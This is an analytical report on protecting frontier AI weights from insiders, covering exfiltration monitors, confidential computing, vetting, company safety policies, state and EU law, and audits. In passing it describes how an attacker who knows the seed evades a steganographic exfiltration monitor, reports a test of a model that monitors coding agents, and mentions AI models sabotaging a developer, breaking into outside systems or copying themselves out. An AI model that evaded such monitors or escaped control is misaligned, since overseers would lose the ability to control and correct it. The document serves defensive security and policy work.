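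This result is stronger than a list of failed attacks because it limits how much data any hiding method could get past the check. But it didn't provide a practical alarm, and Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm without combining evidence, triggering it at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly every stream of honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of the paper's two attacks.

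Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts. Suppose q is 5% and λ is 10. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 10.5, and a clean one halves it. With honest traffic these changes cancel out on average, but three suspicious answers in a row raise the score from 1 to almost 1,160. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever sets it off is provably at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for a possible error in q raises this limit to 1%. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

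In tests on four models, the monitor raised no false alarms. It detected every simulated leak when the attacker didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where honest mismatches are common, which made the leak much slower but harder to detect. The monitor caught some of these leaks, but on one model it caught none within 250 answers at any tested rate (up to about 0.03 bits per token).

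At that rate, a one-terabyte file would need about 260 trillion tokens. A service producing a terabyte of text a day would take about three years to generate that many, or about two weeks if 12.5 gigabytes were enough. Both estimates assume that the attacker uses every answer and the monitor never reacts. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, so this defence cannot protect small secrets.

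An insider is more likely than an outsider to know the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the checking machine is honest, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the attacker can't predict which answers will be checked. These assumptions are reasonable for a hacker who has broken into one server, but they hold against an insider only if the people who run the model have no authority over the checking system.

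### Weights that stay encrypted

Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but they must decrypt them for use because chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers at a practical speed. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware. The owner of the decryption key releases it only after the chip proves, with a secret key built into it, that it is genuine and is running approved software. Even the machine's administrator can't read the protected memory.

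Running the model in a protected area of the hardware is a good defence against copying by administrators and cloud companies' staff, who might otherwise have unlimited access. If the chip runs only signed code, the model is also harder to alter. The protection doesn't stop misuse by someone with permission to query the model, and a person who can approve malicious code for the protected area may be able to defeat it from inside.

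Confidential computing already exists in part. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support it. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not claim their chips resist physical attack. Researchers with physical access have broken some confidential-computing hardware.

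The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. The main drawback for researchers is that debugging is harder on a machine nobody can inspect, while companies face a long wait for suitable chips. The SL5 draft calls for chips that protect their memory without relying on any other processor, encrypt everything they send to one another, and can erase their secrets if someone tampers with them. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers have to request them before the design is final.

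Other proposals would permanently tie a model to particular hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes chips with a unique physical fingerprint, so that a stolen file would run correctly only on the matching chip, and a more radical design with the weights built into the circuits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses protected areas that can move between devices without leaving a usable copy behind, and argues that companies can protect weights with existing hardware.

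Weights built into a chip would be very hard to alter, but the developer couldn't improve them either. The weights must also exist as a file during training and while engineers design the chip. These proposals would therefore best protect finished models running on customers' premises or in other companies' data centres. They would give the least protection to the newest model inside the developer, which is the one an insider would most want.

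### Logs, decoys and watermarks

Monitoring can reveal all three kinds of action, though it doesn't stop them directly. Logs record who opened a file, changed a setting or ran a model, and software searches them for unusual patterns. This takes little of researchers' time but does take away some of their privacy. Its main weakness is the number of false alarms. If staff and programs open sensitive files 100,000 times a day and the software wrongly flags one access in 1,000, somebody has to check 100 false alarms every day.

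Decoys avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's 2024 plan included fake model weights, and the company said in 2025 that it used decoys of some kind. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake file, almost any attempt to copy one deserves investigation. Decoys work best against an intruder or a curious employee searching for the weights. They are less useful against an engineer who works with the real weights every day, and useless against the person who planted them. Anthropic hasn't reported whether a decoy has caught anyone.

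An insider might use AI agents to do the work, and some evidence supports monitoring them. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes tests of a Claude model that looked for harmful actions by the company's programming agents. The model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks that Anthropic had written to be subtle, and 98–100% of the attacks in two simpler sets from outside researchers. However, real traffic produced about 10,000 alerts a week, so a second model discarded the likely false alarms before people reviewed about 20 cases. Anthropic had not tested the second model, so the first model's scores are weak evidence about the system as a whole.

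If prevention fails, a watermark can help show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues compared three defences of the weights themselves: making them harder to compress, making them harder to find, and watermarking them. They favoured watermarking because it needed few resources and the mark was fairly hard to remove. A watermark wouldn't stop a determined leaker, as the leak of Mistral's watermarked model showed.

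### Vetting and insider-risk programmes

Every other measure depends on trustworthy people to approve requests, read alerts and hold keys. Under the SL5 draft, all employees would complete a detailed disclosure form based on the one for American security clearances, and the company would interview the references of those in the top two tiers. It would rescreen everyone, from every 18 months in the lowest tier to every 13 months in the highest. Staff in higher tiers would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those in the top tier would face restrictions on their next job.

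Repeated checks make sense because people change after they are hired. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so a check when he was hired might have found nothing. In an insider-risk programme, security staff, lawyers and the personnel department work together to notice such changes. According to the government standard behind the draft, there is compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime, but using personnel records to look for these signs raises serious privacy concerns.

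Vetting could in principle prevent all three kinds of insider action, including the misuse that most technical measures miss, but it is imprecise because malicious employees are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 employees would misuse their access, and screening flags 90% of such people and 5% of everyone else. For every 1,000 employees screened, it would flag about 51, of whom about 50 would be innocent. A warning sign is a good reason to talk to someone or temporarily reduce their access, but usually a poor reason to dismiss them. Treating every unhappy employee as a suspect may also create the kind of grievance that motivates misuse.

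In a 2025 talk, Thiergart gave other reasons why companies can't simply copy government practice. Clearances take too long for such a fast-moving industry, many technical staff are not American citizens, and dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would slow research too much. Governments do use clearances with AI models. Anthropic's Claude Gov, which refuses fewer national-security requests than the ordinary models, is available only to people with at least a Secret clearance on approved networks. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. No AI developer has published evidence of how well its vetting predicts misuse.

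### Anthropic's controls as a worked case

Anthropic has published more detail than most AI companies about how it protects weights. Its February 2026 report lists ten notable controls. The last column of the table is an assessment of how effective each would be against an employee who already has some legitimate access.

| Control | How it works | Effect on such an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave sensitive areas | Slows copying over the network |
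| Multi-party approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | Prevents copying unless a colleague agrees or is careless |
| Approved software only | Staff devices run only programs on a list | Blocks unapproved copying tools |
| Hardware security keys | Logging in requires a physical key | Little, since the employee has a key |
| Approved devices only | Only company-managed devices can reach systems with weights | Prevents copying straight to a personal computer |
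| Storage restrictions | Cloud systems refuse to save weights outside approved locations | Prevents copying to a private cloud account |
| Short sessions | Privileged accounts must log in again every hour | Little, since the employee can log in again |
| Separated networks | Barriers divide systems of different sensitivity | Restricts the employee to systems needed for the job |
| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for unusual activity | May reveal any action, perhaps too late |
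| Approved locations only | Sensitive systems reject requests from unknown networks | Forces the employee to act from company networks |

Together these controls would probably stop an impulsive employee, who would have to get past several of them at once. Two of the ten do little against someone using their own account, because they are meant to stop outsiders with stolen passwords. Only central monitoring addresses misuse of a model that the employee is allowed to run. Anthropic also states that the programme is not meant to stop insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

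There is little evidence that the controls work. In May 2025 Anthropic reported adding more than 100 controls, but described only some of them. It also said that 5.2% of its staff worked on security or related tasks. It holds several standard security certificates. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its initial design, and hired testers carry out simulated attacks. But Anthropic didn't publish what the testers tried, how far they got or whether any of them took the role of an employee with real access.

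A company could keep the details secret and still report how many simulated insiders reached the weights and how long they took. Comparing companies would require agreed methods. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a specification for top-level security testing second for cost-effectiveness. Their paper discloses that several of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.

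### Administrators and executives

An administrator who runs the controls may be able to change who counts as an approver, raise the data limit, exclude an account from monitoring or delete the record afterwards. A control added to watch the administrators needs administrators of its own, so a company can't solve this problem just by adding more controls.

A company can divide authority so that no single person controls every layer of security. For example, it could give sole control of the logs to a team that doesn't run the models and has no access to the weights. Similarly, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Dividing authority costs money and slows repairs, and in a small company the same few engineers may have to run everything.

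Emergencies create another way around the rules, because the government standard warns against requiring two people's approval when a delay could endanger the public. A company can therefore let any one authorised person shut a model down, but require two to copy it, alter it or turn off its monitoring. An insider could abuse this power, but the company can recover from an unnecessary shutdown much more easily than from a stolen model.

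Executives can get around controls without technical skill by ordering an exception. Exceptions are normal in security work because rules sometimes block something urgent and legitimate. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the improvements it still had to make. It didn't say how many exceptions there were or who could grant them. Under the SL5 draft, a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted tier must take part in any operation on the weights, and the company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its buildings meet the standard. These people all work for the company, and in most companies the chief executive could replace them.

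A split key could limit even the chief executive if someone outside the company's management, such as an independent trustee, held one share of the key. The trustee would need enough technical help to understand each request, and the company would need a spare key share in case the trustee was unavailable. The trustee's approval could be required only for moving the weights out of their enclave or changing the rules that protect them, since requiring it for every experiment would be unworkable. This would affect few researchers and would prevent an executive acting alone from authorising a copy.

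## What developers and governments require against insiders

A company can relax its own security rules whenever it likes, unless it has made a promise that others can enforce. AI developers have published safety policies since 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of them legal duties. These documents record what companies have promised, but they are poor evidence of what companies do. For example, about eleven months after announcing its biological classifiers, Anthropic found that they weren't running on its contractors' traffic.

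### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires stronger protections for more capable models. GovAI notes that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections are mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

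The policy's list of attackers included internal employees, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. But a footnote limited the promise of robust controls against insiders to "basic" ones, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, and insiders working for a state. The previous version of the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

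The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. An engineer who can request access to the right machines is a sophisticated insider even with no criminal skill, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department is a basic one.

Anthropic explains the change in the log at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and the company thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. ASL-3 was also meant for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic mainly worried that such an AI would itself sabotage the company, which requires no theft.

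The argument about weapons leaves out what can happen after a theft. The LLaMA leak showed that one person can give an unguarded model to everyone who wants it. Anthropic may well have been right that jailbreaks are more likely, since outsiders attempt them constantly, but a rarer event can still justify stronger safeguards if nobody can undo it. The argument about sabotage is stronger, although an insider with access could also instruct or retrain an AI to do the sabotage.

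Anthropic called its change a minor revision, but the change made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later the same month, and version 2.2 required it to restrict a model's release and further training if it couldn't meet the standard.

The exclusion may also weaken protection against people still on the list. A criminal group can use the common method of hacking an engineer's account to gain the engineer's access. If a company can't stop the engineer, it may not be able to stop the group either.

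### Whether cloud providers' staff are insiders

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. If an executive at one of the cloud companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

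Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud without exceptions, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another employee gave a different answer, saying that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. On this reading, people with authorised access at a partner company are also insiders, and version 2.2 had excluded sophisticated insiders.

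Habryka estimated that this reading would extend the exclusion to 2,000–3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50–100. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing access in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 people and 22% for 2,500. The Anthropic employee disputed the estimate and thought the exclusion covered fewer people at partner companies than at Anthropic.

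That reply depended on who has permission to use the weights. But version 2.2 defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, which a data-centre manager may have without that permission. The employee admitted to having meant permission and said they didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. Habryka answered that if permission is the test, most data-centre managers and executives are not sophisticated insiders, so the exclusion doesn't cover them and Anthropic had promised to stop them.

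Nobody in the discussion established whether Amazon could keep all of its own staff from reaching customers' data. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers to do this, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to prevent this.

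Habryka seems right about the wording. Security specialists often count partners' staff as insiders, which is sensible when deciding whom to watch. But when a policy excludes insiders, defining them more broadly weakens the promise. The practical danger was probably small at the time. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, and the Anthropic employee doubted that executives would approve one.

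### What version 3 promises and what it recommends

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed in early December.

The recommendations are much stricter about insiders than version 2.2 was. They apply once AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A developer should then be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use its models to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require internal rules on use, backed by compartmentalised access, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The argument must cover theft, unauthorised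 changes to a model, and misuse, including misuse of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product.

Anthropic does not promise to do this itself. For the same stage, it plans to research unconventional ways of securing its systems and to have AI search the logs of its critical development work, but it describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. For models that could help make known weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its February 2026 risk report excluded the same insiders as version 2.2, so the exclusion still seems to apply after the rewrite.

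The company separates its plans from its recommendations because of competition. If one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast development proceeds. This is a good reason for a company not to promise SL5 on its own, but a poor one for not binding its chief executive. For instance, a careful company could give an outside trustee a veto over moving the weights without falling behind a careless competitor.

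Anthropic commits to more in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to relax precautions would be greatest.

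*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, predicts that some readers will regret the loss of hard commitments but points out that Anthropic could always revise them. The 2025 footnote supports this point, because a commitment that Anthropic could rewrite in the month it came due was never very firm.

Anthropic's policy also gives a lot of power to the people it would most need to restrain. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust that helps to govern the company. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them must receive the complete risk reports. Until July, all regular staff were entitled to these reports, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is very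 sensitive. The change lowers the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* serve a similar purpose. The table compares their 2025 versions with Anthropic's current policy. The last column is an assessment of how each promise would affect an insider.

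| Developer and version | Main security promise | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Layered defences, access limited to what each job requires, and outside security audits | Fewer people have access |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends security from SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Covers lone insiders from SL3 upwards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Only a small group of experts may use the most dangerous models, with protection against theft as far as is practicable | Fewer people have access |
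| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models | Covers a lone insider only if "non-state actor" includes employees |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Covers employees without access to the systems that process weights |

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to interpret because RAND has defined the security levels it uses. But the framework recommends only SL2 for models that could help people make weapons, and SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders. It reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Those priorities make sense if the main fear is a loss of control, but they leave the first group of models without security designed to stop an employee who wants to use one as a weapon.

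*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state how much risk they would accept or what would make them pause.

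These scores are for whole frameworks, so a company could have a low score and still guard its weights well. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. For insider misuse, they mainly show that vague promises are normal in this industry, which matters more now that some laws hold companies to what they have written.

### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", so it covers insiders who alter a model as well as those who copy it. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments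 of those risks.

| Law | Developers covered | Duties most relevant to insiders | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of weights and internal use | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
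| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer breaks the law if it doesn't publish a framework, lies about its risks or ignores its own rules. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law does make it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily change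 those duties.

The rules on reporting incidents have a larger gap. Developers must tell California about the theft or alteration of weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft before anyone had used the stolen copy would not have to report it under that rule, even though a warning would be most useful then. The state's emergency officials can't prepare if they don't know a model has been stolen, and other developers can't learn from the failure.

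The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is about 1/800 of the cost of the most expensive training runs. The threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more. The law's protection for employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger may also matter more, because colleagues are often the first to notice an insider behaving strangely.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring the two closer together. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's usual 15 days and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A regulator with permanent staff could ask follow-up questions about a vague framework, which isn't possible under a law that relies mostly on publication.

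The European rules are the most specific about insiders. The AI Act itself requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, but in July 2025 the European Commission published a more detailed code of practice, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The measures in the code's safety and security chapter include background checks on people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to read or change unreleased weights; training staff to recognise insider threats; and confining models so that they can't copy themselves out.

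Signatories of the code may use other measures that achieve the same goals. Even so, a policy that left out everyone who can request access to the systems holding the weights would be hard to reconcile with the code, which requires companies to check those people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act. The fines could be large, since 3% of yearly turnover is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

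A federal law could replace the American state rules. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. To address insider threats, any such bill would need to keep California's clause on internal parties and add a duty to report stolen weights before someone gets hurt.

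### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text sets out four layers of control:

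- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord was a response to several companies' models breaking into outside systems over one summer, and its controls target what models do. It has no specific provision on insiders or the security of weights. Some of its controls would still affect an insider who uses an AI agent to hack a system, because monitoring may detect the hacking whether or not a person ordered it. However, an employee could copy the weights without any of the accord's controls detecting it.

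The board committee is the most useful part against misuse by executives, because an auditor who reports only to the chief executive can't do much if the chief executive abuses the company's models. Reporting to independent directors as well solves this, provided that the directors are willing to act and the chief executive can't easily replace them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

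The auditors will therefore start work about a month before they have a common standard to audit against. This need not be a problem if they spend the month learning how each company works, unless the companies use it to shape the standards around their existing controls. The standards are also the obvious place to correct the accord's omission, by requiring each company to show who can copy or alter its weights and who can use its models without safeguards.

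### What an auditor could verify

Auditors could check much about insider access because most of it leaves records. They could list every account that can reach the weights and compare the list with the account holders' jobs. They could also find out who can add an approver, raise the limit on outgoing data or turn off a log, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force. These facts would be more informative than anything in the published frameworks, and a company could release the totals without helping a thief.

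Checking a random sample of past approvals would reveal common violations but would probably miss an isolated crime. If 1% of approvals broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one approval in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. Auditors also can't prove that nobody has already copied the weights or source code. They can establish at most that the records contain no sign of copying and would have been hard to alter.

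Testing the controls directly would provide better evidence. An auditor could give a skilled tester an ordinary engineer's account and see whether the tester could get the weights out, loosen a classifier or run an unrestricted model for a forbidden purpose. Even if 20 such testers all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a 14% rate would produce 20 straight failures about one time in 20.

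Anthropic's past commitments fall short of an audit of this kind. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy included plans for independent tests and for checking a sample of the company's security controls, but did not require Anthropic to share the results with anyone but management. Version 3.4 provides for an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked, so the company could pass even if an insider stole the weights.

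Reporting on internal use would give auditors something to check. Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules. For each model much more capable than earlier ones, the developer would assess the means, motive and opportunity of both misbehaving AI and malicious insiders. Opportunity is the easiest to audit because it is largely a matter of permissions and logs. Assessing means requires testing the model. People's motives are almost impossible to audit, so a developer should not be able to offset weak controls by expressing confidence in its staff.

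It is difficult for any auditor the company pays to be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the accord. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may offer them. Anthropic's criteria for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable model. Reviewers may not have any financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on work from AI developers.

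*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that the law should go further and require audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who is there every day could notice things that a yearly audit would miss, such as an approver who approves every request. But each evaluator with this access is another insider who could misuse the model. Developers can keep that risk low by letting evaluators read the logs and settings but not change them or copy the weights.

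Habryka's more cynical substitute is poor security, which lets outsiders steal a model and check for themselves whether it is dangerous. Habryka calls this a terrible solution, and it is, because people with no interest in checking could steal the model too.

The hardest thing to audit is whether the rules bind the chief executive, because the records may show only that nobody has tried to break them. A board committee could arrange a test with the chief executive's agreement but without warning the staff. An auditor would have the chief executive order an engineer to copy the weights or switch off a log, with a safe substitute in place of the real system. If the engineer refused and reported the order to the board, that would be better evidence than any written policy.
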